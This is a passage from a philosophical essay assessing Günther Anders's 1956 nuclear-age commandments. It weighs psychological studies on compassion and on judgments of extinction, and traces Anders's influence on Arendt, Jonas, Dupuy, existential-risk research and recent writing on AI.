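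The first experiment has also failed to replicate. Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated it online with 1,177 Americans and the original materials. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and warning them about a donation question did not change this pattern. The warning may have been too weak to test the idea properly. About 59 per cent of unwarned participants expected the question anyway, and a third of those who were warned did not. But the predicted pattern still did not appear when Hagman and colleagues regrouped participants by what they expected. The team included Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll, who had argued that feeling has limits of its own. They did not repeat the other two experiments.

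So there is little reason to be confident that people are holding back much compassion. The replication is mildly encouraging for Anders in another way, because compassion rose with the number of victims. But the number of children accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in compassion, and eight photographs are still few enough to look at one by one.

Telling people that they can feel more does not seem to help either. Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025), in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, ran five experiments with a total of 4,776 participants. Some participants read a short message that empathy is unlimited, that people can increase it, or that their community values it. They then read about people such as Syrian refugees or a man living in poverty. These messages generally raised neither empathy nor donations. A message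 that empathy is *limited* often lowered empathy.

This is a problem for the way Anders opens. He tells readers that they can at best repent the murder of one man, and hopes that the shock will make them try harder, but some may conclude that trying is pointless. He could fairly answer that he wanted people to practise daily, not just read a paragraph on a screen. But longer training has also had mixed results. Tagesson and colleagues describe an earlier programme in which first-year students spent about three hours learning that empathy can grow or that others value it. Eight weeks later they were better at recognising other people's positive emotions, but they felt no more empathy for members of other groups.

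### The unborn as neighbours

In the 1956 essay Anders also explains why people need to widen their sense of time. He thinks the belief in progress had narrowed it, because people who expected the future to arrive by itself had no need to look at it. He writes that people in 1956 could regard 1967 as their future but not the year 2500, and that the year 10,000 seemed as remote to them as 10,000 BC.

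He argues that this attitude no longer fits what people do, because "we throw further than we short-sighted people can see." To a soldier, an enemy is present as soon as he comes within range, however far away he stands. In the same way, people who will live centuries from now are already present to us because our actions can affect them. Anders takes Montaigne's advice to embrace the whole world as one's own city and applies it to time. He expresses this in a proverb from Molussia, a country he invented, which tells people to greet the unborn as their neighbours.

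This demand is easier to meet than the demand to feel a hundred thousand deaths. Anders asks people only to treat the wider horizon as their own, as if looking out from a mountain top, not to foresee particular events. A person can do that without vivid feelings, by remembering to count future people when making decisions. The philosopher Hans Jonas later argued that imagining distant effects is also a duty.

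There is fairly good evidence that reminders change people's judgments about extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from none to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to all. The first step kills far more people, but only the second ends humanity's future. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

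They gave each of 1,251 British participants one of five versions. They then repeated the study with 855 Americans, and repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
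| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The reminder was only a few sentences long, and it roughly doubled the share in both countries. This suggests that many people leave out the distant future because nobody has mentioned it, and that they can take it into account when someone does. The last version is weaker evidence for Anders because it adds that the future will be wonderful, and a reader can reasonably respond to that information without imagining the future any better than before.

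The zebra and sterility versions pose a problem for Anders. More people noticed the loss of the future when fewer human deaths were involved, although the American result for the sterility version narrowly missed significance. Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that people focus on the immediate victims because they feel strongly for them. Anders wants people to feel more for the dead and also to think more about the unborn, and these aims may compete for attention.

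Changing a judgment is also easier than changing a priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of studies. In one, 251 Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight public issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another, the researchers asked half of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the typical probability at which they would make preventing extinction society's top priority from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Yet when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and other issues, they favoured prevention no more than the other half did. In a third study, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size did not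 change participants' priorities either.

These studies did not use the 2019 reminder, so they don't contradict the 2019 result. But they suggest that people can agree that extinction would be far worse than they had thought and still want the government to spend its money on hospitals.

### Imagination and the oath

Even if the exercises worked, a person who had stretched his imagination as far as the bomb would still have no control over it. One can therefore object that Anders offers individuals a remedy for a danger that governments control. Slovic (2007), in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, reached a similar conclusion about genocide. He argued that people cannot rely on moral feelings alone to make them act, and looked to moral argument and international law instead.

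Anders's own theory supports the objection. If people take in only what they can act on, someone who feels powerless will have trouble even starting the exercise. Many people probably feel powerless. In a survey by Coleman and colleagues, Americans rated governments' ability to reduce the risk of extinction at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a typical citizen's at 3.0.

Besides private exercises, Anders proposes a public oath at the end of the 1956 essay. Individuals would take it like conscientious objectors, knowing the danger to themselves. They would swear never to work on anything connected, however indirectly, with making, testing or using the bomb, whatever the pressure from the authorities or public opinion. They would also speak of the bomb as a curse, try to teach people who shrug it off, and openly keep their distance from those who defend it. He hopes that others would follow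 the first few, until anyone who refused the oath looked like a strike-breaker in humanity's struggle to survive.

The oath fits Anders's account of mediality in modern work better than the exercises do. A person who has sworn to refuse can recognise that a job is part of making the bomb, and turn it down, without having to picture a hundred thousand deaths. Anyone has enough imagination for that. He can also keep the promise on days when he feels nothing. Only the people who swear first need unusual imagination, since those who come later can act from shame or loyalty.

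The oath's wording is too broad, though. Many people are indirectly connected to nuclear weapons, including the taxpayers who fund them and the farmers who feed the workers. If the oath covers all of them, almost nobody can keep it. Anders also says nothing about supporting people who lose their jobs by keeping it.

The larger problem is that refusal stops a project only if the people who refuse are hard to replace. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, and the work went on without him. He achieved more as an organiser, when in 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately and did some of the groundwork for the test ban of 1963.

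## How have later thinkers used the text and its ideas?

Anders hoped his oath would spread from a few people to everyone. His ideas spread slowly and mostly among other philosophers, and it is often hard to tell whether a later writer took them from him or reached them independently.

### Arendt, Jaspers and Jonas

The closest early parallel is the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958) by Hannah Arendt, Anders's former wife. Aphelis prints it beside the commandments. Arendt worried that people might become permanently unable to think and speak about the things they can do. They would then need machines to think for them and would become slaves of their own know-how.

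Arendt worried about understanding, because she thought modern science was moving into mathematics that nobody could put into ordinary words. Anders's bomber crews could easily say what a bomb does, but they lacked a picture of it and a feeling about it. His book and the commandments appeared before her book, and the two still wrote to each other, so she may have had him in mind, but the likeness alone does not show that she did.

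Grelz (2025) argues in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* that Anders also anticipated Karl Jaspers and Hans Jonas. All three feared that humanity might die out or lose what makes it human. They thought fear could serve a moral purpose, and they wanted an ethics that reached further in space and time than the old duties to one's neighbours.

These resemblances are broad enough to fit many people in the 1950s. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had already complained in their manifesto that people scarcely imagined that the danger was to themselves and their grandchildren.

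Grelz herself thinks it unlikely that Anders influenced Jaspers. Jaspers gave a radio lecture on the bomb in 1956, the year Anders's book came out, and had written about humanity's approaching ruin a quarter-century earlier. In April 1958 Anders asked Arendt to point Jaspers to a 1957 newspaper article on the bomb, probably the "Commandments", but there is no sign that she did. Anders disliked Jaspers's published lecture and complained to Arendt that "no one is moved in this way." Jaspers relied on reason and political principles rather than on imagination, which was Anders's approach.

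The evidence on Jonas is much better. He and Anders had met as students in Husserl's seminar and stayed friends. Jonas's *Philosophical Essays* (1974) recommends a "healthy fear" of our own "Promethean" power. Grelz found that before publishing it, Jonas wrote to Anders to apologise for coming too close to his arguments. Anders replied kindly that he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father. The apology shows that Jonas knew Anders's arguments and saw the likeness, but not which ideas he took, since two friends with the same teachers might have reached some of them separately.

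In his mature work *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that people who use modern technology have a duty to picture its distant effects, and a second duty to summon a feeling that fits what they have pictured. The feeling will not come by itself, because the harm will fall on people who do not exist yet. These duties are very close to Anders's command to widen the moral imagination.

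Anders wanted people to feel as much fear as a known danger warranted, while Jonas, in his "heuristics of fear," also used fear to find out what the danger was. Jonas thought people find out what they value most clearly when they see it in danger. Someone who imagines parents ordering children to a specification, for example, may discover that he cares about something in human birth that he had never needed to name. For decisions under uncertainty, Jonas added the rule that the bad forecast should count for more than the good one when humanity itself is at stake.

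### Enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built a theory partly on Anders's version of the flood story, which he retells in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Nobody listens to Noah's warnings, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes as if someone close to him had died. A crowd gathers and asks who is dead. He tells them that they are, and when they ask when it happened, he says "Tomorrow." He has come to mourn them today because after the flood nobody will be left to do it. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help build an ark "so that it may become false." A roofer soon joins them.

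Dupuy takes from Anders the idea that people can know about a catastrophe without believing in it. He uses this idea to criticize the precautionary principle, which he reads as based on the view that people fail to act because they lack knowledge. He argues that more research will not help people who can't believe the results they already have. He proposes treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, looking back on it as if it had happened, and then working to prevent it.

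If the catastrophe is fixed, though, nobody can prevent it. Dupuy accepts that this is a paradox, but replies that people already think this way about tragedies, since a fatal accident seems avoidable until it happens and inevitable afterwards. In *Anders et la menace nucléaire*, he applies the theory to nuclear war, saying that it will necessarily come but that people can keep putting it off. He takes this idea of a reprieve (*Frist*) from Anders.

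Ware (2022), in *Beginning Again at the End*, credits enlightened doomsaying to both Anders and Dupuy, but the theory of time is Dupuy's, and the parable doesn't depend on it. Noah makes people's deaths vivid to the carpenter, who helps because he thinks they can still escape drowning. People can also act without believing that a disaster is certain. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of those gases, although everyone involved thought the disaster was avoidable.

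The ozone case also helps with a difficulty that Dupuy takes from Jonas. People laugh at prophets of doom when nothing happens, but perhaps nothing happened because people listened to them, so that "to have been wrong may have been their merit." This is fair, but it could excuse any false alarm, so one has to check whether anybody acted on the warning and whether the action could have made the difference. In the ozone case, people did act, and their action could have made the difference.

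### The translation of 1956

Anders had less influence in English partly because few people could read him. The magazine *Dissent* printed two excerpts from his main work in 1956, but the rest of the first volume did not appear in English until 23 December 2025, when the University of Minnesota Press published Christopher John Müller's translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*.

Several magazines carried essays on Anders in the following year. Writing in the socialist magazine Against the Current (2026), the historian Jason Dawsey says that interest had already been growing for a decade, and attributes much of it to worries about climate change, new weapons and automation. Earlier publications support his timeline. Müller and Mellor's *Utopia Inverted* (2019) introduced a journal issue devoted to Anders, and in 2024 the Brooklyn Rail published an essay on what would happen if one replaced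 "atom" with "climate" in his texts.

Some of Anders's new admirers praise him too highly. *Günther Anders as Prophet*, an essay on the Political Theology Network's website, places him among the prophets whom people recognise only well after the fact. The nuclear war he feared has not happened, and his past unpopularity is no reason to judge his argument less strictly.

### The dead and the unborn

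Anders opens the commandments by arguing that killing the mankind of today would also kill the mankind of the past and of the future. The dead would die again, because nobody would remember them. People who might have lived later would never exist, because without a today "no to-morrow can become a to-day." Time would have been an episode between two nothingnesses, with nobody to tell them apart.

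Taken literally, the claim about the past is false. If humanity ends tomorrow, it will still be true that Cleopatra lived. Anders half admits this when he writes that the forgotten will be *as though* they had never been. But well over a hundred billion people have been born, and almost none of them left even a name, so if being forgotten is a second death, nearly all of them had died it long before 1945. Anders could reply that historians and archaeologists can still recover something of their lives as long as there are people to do the work. Losing that possibility would be a real loss, though a small one compared with the deaths of everyone alive.

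Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, reports that Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, places Anders among the writers who think extinction would be bad because it would leave humanity's business unfinished. Anders held that past, present and future people form a "League of Generations", so the end of humanity would make the efforts of the dead vain. James Murray, for example, edited the *Oxford English Dictionary* for 36 years and died in 1915, before it was finished. His project survived his death because his colleagues completed it in 1928, but it would have failed if humanity had ended in 1916.

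Torres would like humanity to finish its scientific picture of the world, but regards this as a preference, not a moral reason. That seems right for most projects. The living have no general duty to complete what their ancestors began, which often included conquest. Mantella also describes the philosopher Ernest Partridge's version of the argument, which concerns the living instead of the dead. People who knew that nobody would come after them would find much of their own work pointless. This would harm them only if they knew the end was coming, and a sudden nuclear war might give them half an hour's warning.

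The claim about the future faces a different objection. A person who never exists does not die, and there is nobody for whom his non-existence could be bad. Torres, who accepts this, distinguishes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) between *going* extinct, which can involve enormous suffering and early death, and *being* extinct, which nobody experiences. On Torres's "equivalence view", the badness of extinction is just the badness of going extinct, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

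People who could exist seem to matter in at least one kind of case. Most of us think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony and die young. If we decide against it, that child never exists, but we still think the life the child would have had gave us a reason. Someone who accepts this needs to explain why possible misery counts and possible happiness doesn't. Philosophers have offered explanations, but none has won general agreement.

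The best-known argument on the other side comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which is also the source of the thought experiment in Schubert and colleagues' surveys. Torres explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that in Parfit's original version, the first step is from peace to a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and the second is from that war to one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second step was far worse because it would prevent all the lives and achievements that could have followed.

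With eight billion people alive, the first step would kill 7.92 billion and the second 80 million more. If only those deaths count, the first step is 99 times as bad. Torres also cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasts another ten million years. If the loss of each of those future lives counts as much as a death, the second step is about 63,000 times as bad as the first. A better estimate would not settle the disagreement, since the two sides disagree about whether to count those people at all.

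Anders had reached a similar conclusion 27 years earlier, but Parfit argued for it better. Anders never separated the loss of the future from the killing of everyone alive, so readers horrified by his opening cannot tell which of the two horrifies them. Parfit's comparison holds the killing nearly constant and changes only what comes afterwards. It also brings out a consequence that Anders did not discuss. If extinction is special because of the loss of past and future, then a peaceful and voluntary end to humanity would be a catastrophe too. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted this and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes," but many of Anders's readers would disagree.

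Dupuy accepts only the first half of Anders's argument. He agrees that closing off the future would destroy the meaning of the past, but says we can never take a genuinely personal interest in anonymous people who may not come to exist. He thinks our duty is to ourselves, here and now. Anders, by contrast, thought people should learn to take this interest, and wanted them to greet the unborn as their neighbours.

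Concern for the unborn can lead people to neglect the living. Torres points out that Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who shares Parfit's view, concluded that, other things being equal, saving lives in rich countries matters more than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the distant future. Mantella fears a "dictatorship of the future", in which talk of an absolute evil silences every more immediate complaint. Beckstead's conclusion does not follow from anything Anders wrote, because Anders made no calculations of this kind. But Anders's claim that every other subject depends on the survival of mankind can also lead people to neglect those subjects.

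Killing everybody alive would be terrible on both Torres's view and Parfit's, so Anders's case against the bomb doesn't need either half of the argument. Anders needs to appeal to the dead and the unborn only for his further claim that extinction is a different *kind* of evil from a very large massacre.

### Existential-risk research

Few people who study human extinction cite Anders, although Parfit's argument concerns the same danger as the commandments. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of *existential risk*, a risk of extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future, in the early 2000s. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, observes that writers in the field believed they were almost alone. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that three serious books and one major paper on the subject had recently appeared. Hecker answers that Heidegger,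 Arendt and Anders had discussed closely related questions decades before.

This neglect distorts the history, though it is understandable, since Anders offers no probabilities to researchers who want to estimate and reduce risks. The historian Thomas Moynihan, author of *X-Risk* (2020), writes in Tank that early signs of the idea that extinction is uniquely bad appeared in 1958, when Russell argued that even a worldwide tyranny would be better than extinction because people could recover from it. Anders had published his argument about the loss of all future people a year earlier.

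The main exception is Torres (2024), whose book *Human Extinction* takes the title of its first chapter, "An Apocalypse Without Kingdom", from Anders. Anders meant that nothing would follow a nuclear war, whereas Christians expected the kingdom of God to follow the end of the world.

More philosophers may take up Anders, since Brewer (2026), in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, says that those concerned with extinction are "currently rediscovering" him. Brewer also finds a contradiction in his work. Anders holds that the bomb changed the basic conditions of human history, but also that nothing really new can happen after it. If one invention could change those conditions, it is hard to see why another could not.

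### Writing on AI

Brewer's point matters to anyone who applies Anders to artificial intelligence, because they have to give up Anders's belief that the atomic age is the last one. The political theorist Elke Schwarz applied his ideas to AI in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), where she argued that people's capacity for responsibility will waste away unless they exercise their moral imagination. In *Technological Totalitarianism* (August 2026), she quotes his description of machines that "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while humans stand by, "washing their hands in innocence."

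In the 1956 book, Anders gives an example from the Korean War, when he says the American authorities let a computer decide whether to adopt General Douglas MacArthur's plans for a wider war. This is doubtful, because President Truman's government explained at length to the Senate in 1951 its political and military reasons for rejecting those plans. But the worry is still reasonable, because an official who approves a computer's list of targets at a few seconds each has formally decided every case and may have thought about none of them. This is mediality with a machine in place of the office. A machine's advice need not have this effect, though. A doctor who has to explain why she overruled a program may think harder than she would have alone.

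Robert Bellafiore of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applies Anders's ideas to the people who build AI. Writing in *Compact* (2026), he notes that employees of the leading laboratories warn that their own systems could destroy humanity, and says Anders would not have been surprised. Bellafiore thinks the Promethean gap lets them carry on despite knowing this. He cites the commandments for the idea that people have to prevent the end every day. Since nobody can unlearn how to build the bomb or AI, he concludes that the only hope is to enlarge the moral imagination.

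A simpler explanation of why the developers carry on is that they believe a more careless rival will build the system anyway. A developer who believes this can picture the disaster vividly and still go to work. Stretching his imagination would not change that calculation, but an enforceable agreement with the rival might. Bellafiore also leaves out the oath to refuse the work, which is the part of Anders that fits these developers best, and he recounts Eatherly's anguish without mentioning Huie's doubts about it.

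The bomb may be a poor model for AI. Anders's argument that the bomb is not a means does not apply to a technology that may help to cure diseases, or to oil and coal, which the Brooklyn Rail's experiment with "climate" brings in. Refusing a useful technology can also lead to deaths. People also knew fairly well what a hydrogen bomb would do if someone used it, whereas experts disagree about what AI will do. Torres, who takes extinction very seriously, is "quite skeptical" of the arguments that AI will cause it. Anders's advice to feel as much fear as the danger warrants is little help when people disagree about how great the danger is.

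The philosopher Sasha Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (September 2026), cites Anders and the Promethean gap but notices that people imagine AI's benefits vividly. Investors and company heads describe cured diseases, abundance and life beyond Earth, while disaster is described in terms of probabilities and "alignment failures". She suggests that the trouble may be a clash between two ways of imagining the end rather than a lack of imagination. This improves on Anders, who wrote as if imagination lagged behind everything people make. It also gives his exercises in imagination a more modest purpose. Someone weighing a useful technology could try to picture its harms in as much detail as its advertised benefits, but would still need evidence of how likely each of them is.

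Jonas's rule that the bad forecast should count for more is a stronger reply. It is somewhat persuasive when the harm would be permanent, because people can adopt a delayed technology later but cannot undo extinction. But people can invent a story of extinction about almost any new technology, including the vaccines that might prevent a deadly pandemic. The rule is usable only if a bad forecast must meet some threshold of evidence before it outweighs a good one. Jonas wanted it to apply only to serious possibilities, but people disagree about whether the bad forecasts for AI are serious possibilities.
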